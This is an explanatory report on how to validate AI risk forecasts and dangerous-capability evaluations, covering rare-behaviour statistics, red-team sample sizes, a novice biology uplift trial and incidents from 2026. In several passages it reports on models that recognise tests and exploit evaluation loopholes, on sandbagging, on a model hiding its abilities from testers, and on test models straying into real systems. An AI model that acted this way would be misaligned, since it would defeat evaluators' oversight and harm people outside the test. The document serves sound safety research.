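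OpenAI has used its simulations to decide on safeguards before release, so it may prevent some of the misbehaviour it predicts, which would make the original forecast too high. Unlike a hospital, a developer can solve this problem by repeating the simulation with the corrected model and leaving the new forecast unchanged for comparison with the observed rate.

### Behaviour too rare to appear

A behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Researchers would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if people had a billion conversations with the model, it would happen about 100 times. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial tests for rarer and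 more severe failures, which would include catastrophic misuse.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare behaviour from more common behaviour. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it refuses in one test might produce a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. They estimate the probability of a dangerous answer for each prompt in a small sample, rank the prompts by that probability, and extend the trend among the riskiest ones to a larger number of prompts.

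Let p be the probability of a bad answer for the riskiest prompt expected among n prompts. The method assumes that −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n. Suppose p is 0.1% for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 1% for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −log p falls by a third with each tenfold increase in n, and the method predicts p to be 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

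Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts that another AI model had written to obtain information about 19 dangerous substances. They fitted the trend to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The predictions were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some predictions must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the average error was about 1.5-fold.

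Estimating the probability for each prompt is slow when bad answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, speed it up with *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that misbehaves often, then give each bad answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the answer from the unsafe version

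The estimate is the sum of the weights of the bad answers, divided by the number of answers sampled. If 400 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are bad and their average weight is 1/4,000, the original model's estimated rate is 0.4 / 4,000, or 1 in 10,000. The weights undo the uneven sampling, as in the correction for verification bias.

With this method, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also showed that a few attempts per prompt can be misleading. When they took only the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

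Small changes in wording also had large effects. Rephrasing one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A forecast of rare behaviour therefore depends heavily on having the right mix of prompts, including the exact wording people use.

Neither method has been tested against real use. Jones and colleagues simulated deployment with more prompts from the same artificial source, at most about 1,000 times as many as in the original sample. Angell and colleagues used standard test questions and rewordings of them, and their method requires access to a model's internal workings. The GPT-5.4 study did compare forecasts with real conversations, but its lowest forecast, for extremism, was still 1.3 per 100,000, and the rate in production was three and a half times as high.

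A developer could test extrapolation on its own records by using a small sample to forecast how often a rare behaviour occurs, then counting cases in a much larger sample. But a grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 replies would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every true case of a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million. The developer would need a grader with a far lower false-alarm rate, or a second assessment of every flagged reply.

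## Dangerous-capability evaluations as screening tests

Catastrophic misuse is too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations, so developers test for the abilities that would make it possible. Before they release a model, they check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. If it could, they add safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers or checks on who may use the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks set out how the companies plan to manage risks as their models become more capable.

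A dangerous-capability evaluation screens a model. A positive result is a score above a capability threshold, and the response is extra safeguards. A developer screens a few models a year, each of which may be used by millions of people, whereas a health service screens thousands of people, each with their own outcome.

### What should a positive result predict?

A capability evaluation could have any of three target events, which differ in how easily anyone can observe them.

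| Target event | How to observe it |
|---|---|
| The model can do the task outside the test | Repeat the task under realistic conditions |
| Someone gains real help from the model | Compare people with and without the model, or look for misuse in its records |
| Harm occurs | Investigate attacks and trace them back to a model |

The same test can look excellent or useless depending on which outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the models that test positive can do the task, 30% of those give someone real help with it, and harm follows within a year for 1% of the models that gave help. The positive predictive value (PPV) is then 90% for ability, 27% for help and 0.27% for harm. The PPV cannot rise from one outcome to the next, because each outcome requires the one before it.

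Evaluations also differ in which steps between capability and harm they measure. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, separately measures what a model knows, how often it refuses, and how harmful its answers are when it doesn't. Measuring knowledge alone overstates the risk when a model knows hazardous facts but refuses to share them. A high refusal rate can hide the risk, because one usable answer may be enough to cause harm.

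*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. These capability scores don't measure either one, and they give little information about them until someone has estimated how many people would try to misuse the model and how far they would succeed.

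### Applying the six premises

A validation applies in a new setting only if the target event, the meaning of a score and the behaviour of those tested stay the same. The original study must also have observed enough events and accounted for the response to positive results. Hardly any validation studies exist for capability evaluations, but these conditions still show what would go wrong if someone treated a test result as a forecast.

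Even if everyone agreed that ability was the target event, its relation to the score might not be stable. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Users can also connect a released model to software that the evaluators never tried, which may let it do things it could not do in the test.

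Models may also adapt to the test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. In experiments, some models have deliberately scored below their ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A model that recognises a biology test might therefore give wrong answers on purpose.

Missed events are very hard to count. Someone who plans an attack with help from a model that passed its tests has good reason to hide that help, and an investigator who later finds a weapon may never learn what software its maker used. The developer can search its own records, but it is likely to search harder if the model tested positive for a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues note that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work.

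There are very few cases, and they are related. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, shows how much a result can depend on the choice of models. Capability had a correlation of about −0.45 with a measure of misalignment in the first 21 models, +0.07 in the 19 added later, and −0.16 in all 40.

Models from the same company also resembled each other. After adjustment for capability, the company accounted for roughly a third of the variation in one safety ranking and more than half in another. If we treat those shares as correlations between models from the same company, 40 models from eight companies of equal size would provide about as much information as 12 to 17 independent models. Even 17 would be too few to estimate sensitivity, because only some of them would have the capability being tested.

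If safeguards work, they prevent the event that the evaluation predicts. To find out whether the evaluation was right, researchers therefore need to test the model with its safeguards switched off. They can do this with trusted participants in a controlled setting for the first two target events, but not for harm itself.

Developers often declare a positive result as a precaution, without having established that the model has the dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This may have been sensible, but the result is hard to check because the statement would still be true if the model turned out to give novices no help. A trial could test a forecast such as "we think there is a 20% chance that this model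 would double a novice's success rate."

### How much a clean result proves

When an evaluation finds no dangerous answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often they occur. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much such a result should change anyone's mind. The paper is a single-author preprint that no journal had reviewed, but its mathematics is simple enough to check by hand.

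Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a share p of the test prompts if it is risky, and to a smaller share rp if it is acceptable. The ratio r is 0.5 when "acceptable" means half the risky rate. If the answers are independent, the likelihood ratio of a clean result on n prompts is:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

For p = 0.1%, r = 0.5 and 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, the ratio is (0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. Someone who started with a 50% probability that the model is risky rather than acceptable would lower it to only 44%.

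To find the number of prompts that would bring the ratio down to a target τ, one takes logarithms:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p × (1 − r)]

The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for r = 0.5. Recalculating them from the formulas gives the same numbers.

| What a clean result would achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
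| Leave a risky model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Suppose a clean result is meant to cut the odds that a model is risky to a hundredth of what they were. A suite of that size is plenty if a risky model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, but more than 40 times as many prompts are needed if the rate is 0.01%. If developers can test at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds once the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

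How small τ should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, release is justified when the odds that the model is dangerous are below 1 to L. With L = 100, someone who starts from even odds needs a clean result to cut those odds to a hundredth of their starting value. Someone who starts from odds of 1 to 10 needs it to cut them only to a tenth. The required sample size therefore depends on a prior judgement that the benchmark can't supply.

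The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the table's assumptions. With r = 0.5, the table compares a risky rate with one half as large, which is a small difference to detect. If "acceptable" meant that the model never gives a harmful answer, about half as many prompts would be enough. More prompts are needed when many share a template, because prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 153 independent ones.

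Two of Kaur's remarks need correcting. Kaur is arithmetically right that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure when harm is common, as with 520 prompts and a rate of 1%. But both results then favour the acceptable model, because a risky model should fail about five times and an acceptable one two or three times. Kaur also says that a clean result is almost no evidence about whether a model can produce a harmful output, however many prompts the evaluators try. By the paper's own formula, this holds only if a capable model would very rarely produce such an output. A model that would do so on 0.1% of prompts has about a 0.005% chance of producing none in 10,000 prompts.

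### Testing the test on a model known to be dangerous

Skilled testers do much better than a fixed list of prompts, and the same formula covers them. Let q₁ be the probability that their whole campaign finds the dangerous ability in a model that has it, and q₀ the probability that it reports the ability in an acceptable model. A clean result from n independent campaigns has a likelihood ratio of:

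[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

For a single campaign, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, as for a negative medical test. If the sensitivity (q₁) is 90% and the false-positive rate (q₀) is 10%, one clean campaign cuts the odds to a ninth, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If q₀ is 85%, the ratio is only 0.67, so a clean result from testers who report a problem in nearly every model is weak evidence. A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the ones before it.

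Evaluators need to know q₁ to calculate any of this. They can measure q₁ with a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability.

A positive control also needs to be repeated. If ten campaigns detect the ability nine times, the 95% interval for q₁, the probability of detecting the ability when it is present, runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Even with no false alarms, a campaign that doesn't detect the ability in a new model might then reduce the odds that the model has it to less than 1% of their earlier value, or only to 44%.

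The control must also behave as the new model would. Suppose q₁ is 90% on the control, but the new model recognises half of the campaigns and hides its ability in those. Its true q₁ is then 45%, so a clean result cuts the odds to 61% of their earlier value instead of 11%. A positive control alone can't reveal this, because the developers may have trained the control to show everything it can do.

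### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best outcome data so far concern the second target event, whether someone gains real help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

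The trial measured how much the models helped participants when run without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. It left out other obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the steps into one continuous project.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of 77 people with the models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of 76 without them (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted much higher rates. This is one of the few cases where a forecast about dangerous capabilities can be compared with an outcome.

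| | Predicted | Observed | Predicted successes | Observed successes | O/E ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With models | 27.0% | 5.2% | 20.8 | 4 | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.47) |
| Internet only | 12.0% | 6.6% | 9.1 | 5 | 0.55 (0.18 to 1.22) |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with a model, but it is less clear that they overestimated how much a model helps. Their forecasts imply that a model multiplies the success rate by 2.25. The observed ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the trial's nine successes are too few to rule out the forecast. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

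Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with the models succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

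Benchmarks had suggested a much larger benefit from models than the laboratory trial found. Models already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on a computer instead of in a laboratory. Those with a model scored 27.7% on a virology test, compared with 5.1% for those without one. The overall improvement was 4.16-fold, which appears to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. Both figures are above the upper limit of the laboratory trial's interval, although the two studies used different people and tasks.

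One explanation is that laboratory skill comes from practice, which written advice can't replace. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, based on the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis of the DNA task counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones, often because a model had advised them badly. Only 29 used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, which is 41% of the 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

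The 29 may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with the right materials. But if bad advice held people back, better models could remove that obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This evidence comes from the models' answers, not from new participants, so it is itself a kind of benchmark, but it is still a good reason not to apply the trial's result to later models.

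Nobody has measured how much harm results from help of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is a judgement, and there may never be enough outbreaks to test it.

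### What can the incidents of 2026 validate?

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test reached real computer systems outside the test. Evaluators therefore have real-world outcomes for cyberattacks of a kind they lack for biology. One such event shows that the model involved could do something outside an exercise, which is enough to refute a claim that it can't.

To check whether the incidents support earlier cyber evaluations, a researcher would have to find each model's last evaluation before its incident and record whether the result was positive. A positive result followed by a breach is a true positive for ability. But most cyber evaluations test whether a model can attack a system when told to, not whether it will stray beyond its assigned targets. An evaluation could have rated a model's ability correctly while its developers were wrong about whether it would stray. Counting the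 breach as a success for the evaluation would then be like counting a minor security infraction as a success for a polygraph programme meant to catch spies.

If there were five breaches and all the models involved had tested positive, the test's estimated sensitivity would be 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 100%. But if every advanced model tested that year was positive, the estimate would be 100% whatever the test measured. The researcher therefore also needs data on models that tested negative and had the same opportunity to reach outside systems. If copies of one model caused all five breaches in the same test environment, the breaches are closer to one independent event than to five.

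The rate is just as uncertain. Five breaches would be a rate of 0.5% in 1,000 test runs but 0.0005% in a million. Without knowing how many runs had some path outside the test environment, nobody can estimate the rate or tell whether a later fall in incidents reflects safer models or fewer tests.

The same problem affects reports of deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. These reports establish that misuse happens, but they can't show how much more often it happens with models that crossed a threshold, or how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI.

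### Does a precautionary test need validation?

Critics argue that capability evaluations are proxies that nobody has checked against the events that matter. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the *evaluation gap*. They argue that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are supposed to, that good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and that no test before release can cover every way a model might fail. They add that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The biology trial supports the critics, since its effect was much smaller than benchmark scores would have led someone to expect.

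Defenders of these evaluations can reply that validating them would mean waiting for a catastrophe. The threshold formula for medical treatment supports this argument up to a point. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 100 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%, even if 99 of every 100 positive results are false alarms. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, likewise argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and that researchers should plan their studies accordingly.

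The precautionary argument justifies acting before any harm has occurred, but developers still need evidence about the test. If dangerous and harmless models were equally likely to test positive, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a positive result would leave the probability of danger unchanged. The developer would have as much reason to add safeguards to models that tested negative as to those that tested positive. Precaution can justify a low threshold for acting, but a test can help a developer decide which models need safeguards only if it separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

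Precaution is also no reason to trust a clean result, because developers need stronger evidence that a model is safe when a miss would be very harmful, as Kaur's formula shows. An unvalidated test can therefore be a reasonable basis for adding safeguards but a poor one for omitting them. Critics of the polygraph found officials using it in the second way when they treated a passed test as clearance.

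False alarms also do harm, because they lead to filters that block legitimate researchers and delays that postpone benefits. Bengio and colleagues describe an *evidence dilemma*, in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed. Checking the evaluations against intermediate events would reduce the dilemma, because such events are common enough to count and can occur without anyone being harmed.

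### A validation that could be done now

The developer would first write down probabilities for each new model, such as the probability that an independent team will get it to complete a set of realistic tasks within three months, and the probability that a trial will find that it at least doubles novices' success. The developer should also do this for models below the threshold, because only their results provide information about misses.

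Some details of dangerous-capability tests could help an attacker, so the developer can't simply publish them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep a secure register, where independent reviewers would examine the test plan before anyone collects data. *Safety, or Just Capability?* gives a small example of what an advance forecast adds. Before its final round of data, the paper predicted that the overall correlation would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that the correlation's interval would exclude the earlier −0.44. The correlation fell in the predicted range, but the interval still included −0.44, so readers can see that the second prediction failed.

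Probability forecasts are quick to check when the outcomes are common. If a developer gave each of 20 independent events a 50% chance and only five happened, that would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too high, because five or fewer would happen only about 2% of the time if the forecasts were right. If the developer had given each event a 1% chance, it would take several hundred forecasts to reveal even a large error.

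Counting each task, rather than each model, as a case gives a larger sample, but results from the same model may be correlated, which reduces the information each case adds. Ten models attempting 50 tasks each make 500 cases. If the correlation between results from one model were 0.3, the design effect would be 15.7, and the 500 cases would be equivalent to only about 32 independent ones. That might be enough to compare average predicted success with average observed success, but not to calibrate the test separately for biology and cybersecurity.

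Trials with people are slower and should be reserved for a few models. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, the model alone and people with the model. They measure *uplift*, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. They suggest a trial large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold one. The biology trial met that standard, since a fivefold increase from 6.6% would have produced about 25 successes instead of the four that occurred. Detecting a twofold increase would require a far larger trial.

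The ratio is unreliable when the task is very hard. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign that the model gives people a new ability. But with 76 people in the comparison group, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, so a single success in the other group could be due to chance. Measuring how far people get through the task, as the biology trial did, makes the comparison depend less on a few successes.

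The trial's tasks are also stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar safe tasks before extending the result to a dangerous task. They give explaining more than 25% of the variation in new data as an example of a sufficient standard. A prediction that meets this standard could still leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, so it is a weak basis for deciding that a model is safe.

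They would also use completed trials to estimate the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores. This would help because new models can come out before a trial ends, as when OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week biology trial. But each trial adds only one or a few models to the data, so an equation with many benchmarks would overfit. It would be safer to start with a single benchmark score and register its prediction before the next trial.

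A useful incident report after a model's release would give the number of conversations or agent runs as a denominator, along with the share that somebody reviewed and the number of confirmed cases of misuse. It would also give the results of reviewing a random sample that no filter had flagged, since readers otherwise can't tell how much misuse the filters missed. Existing disclosures rarely include even the basic counts. In nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one measure of harmful answers with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. In that case, Anthropic's report on Claude 2, four of 328 prompts produced at least one harmful answer. The company had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so a reader can't calculate the share of harmful answers.

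Somebody other than the developer should check the results, since a company that wants to release a model benefits when testing finds nothing dangerous. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that scientists from 11 countries helped to draw up, calls for secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it. Auditors could run the positive controls, keep some test tasks secret and choose which unflagged conversations to review. They could also hold the developer to a rule, agreed before the outcomes are known, that sets how many failed forecasts would require a new threshold.
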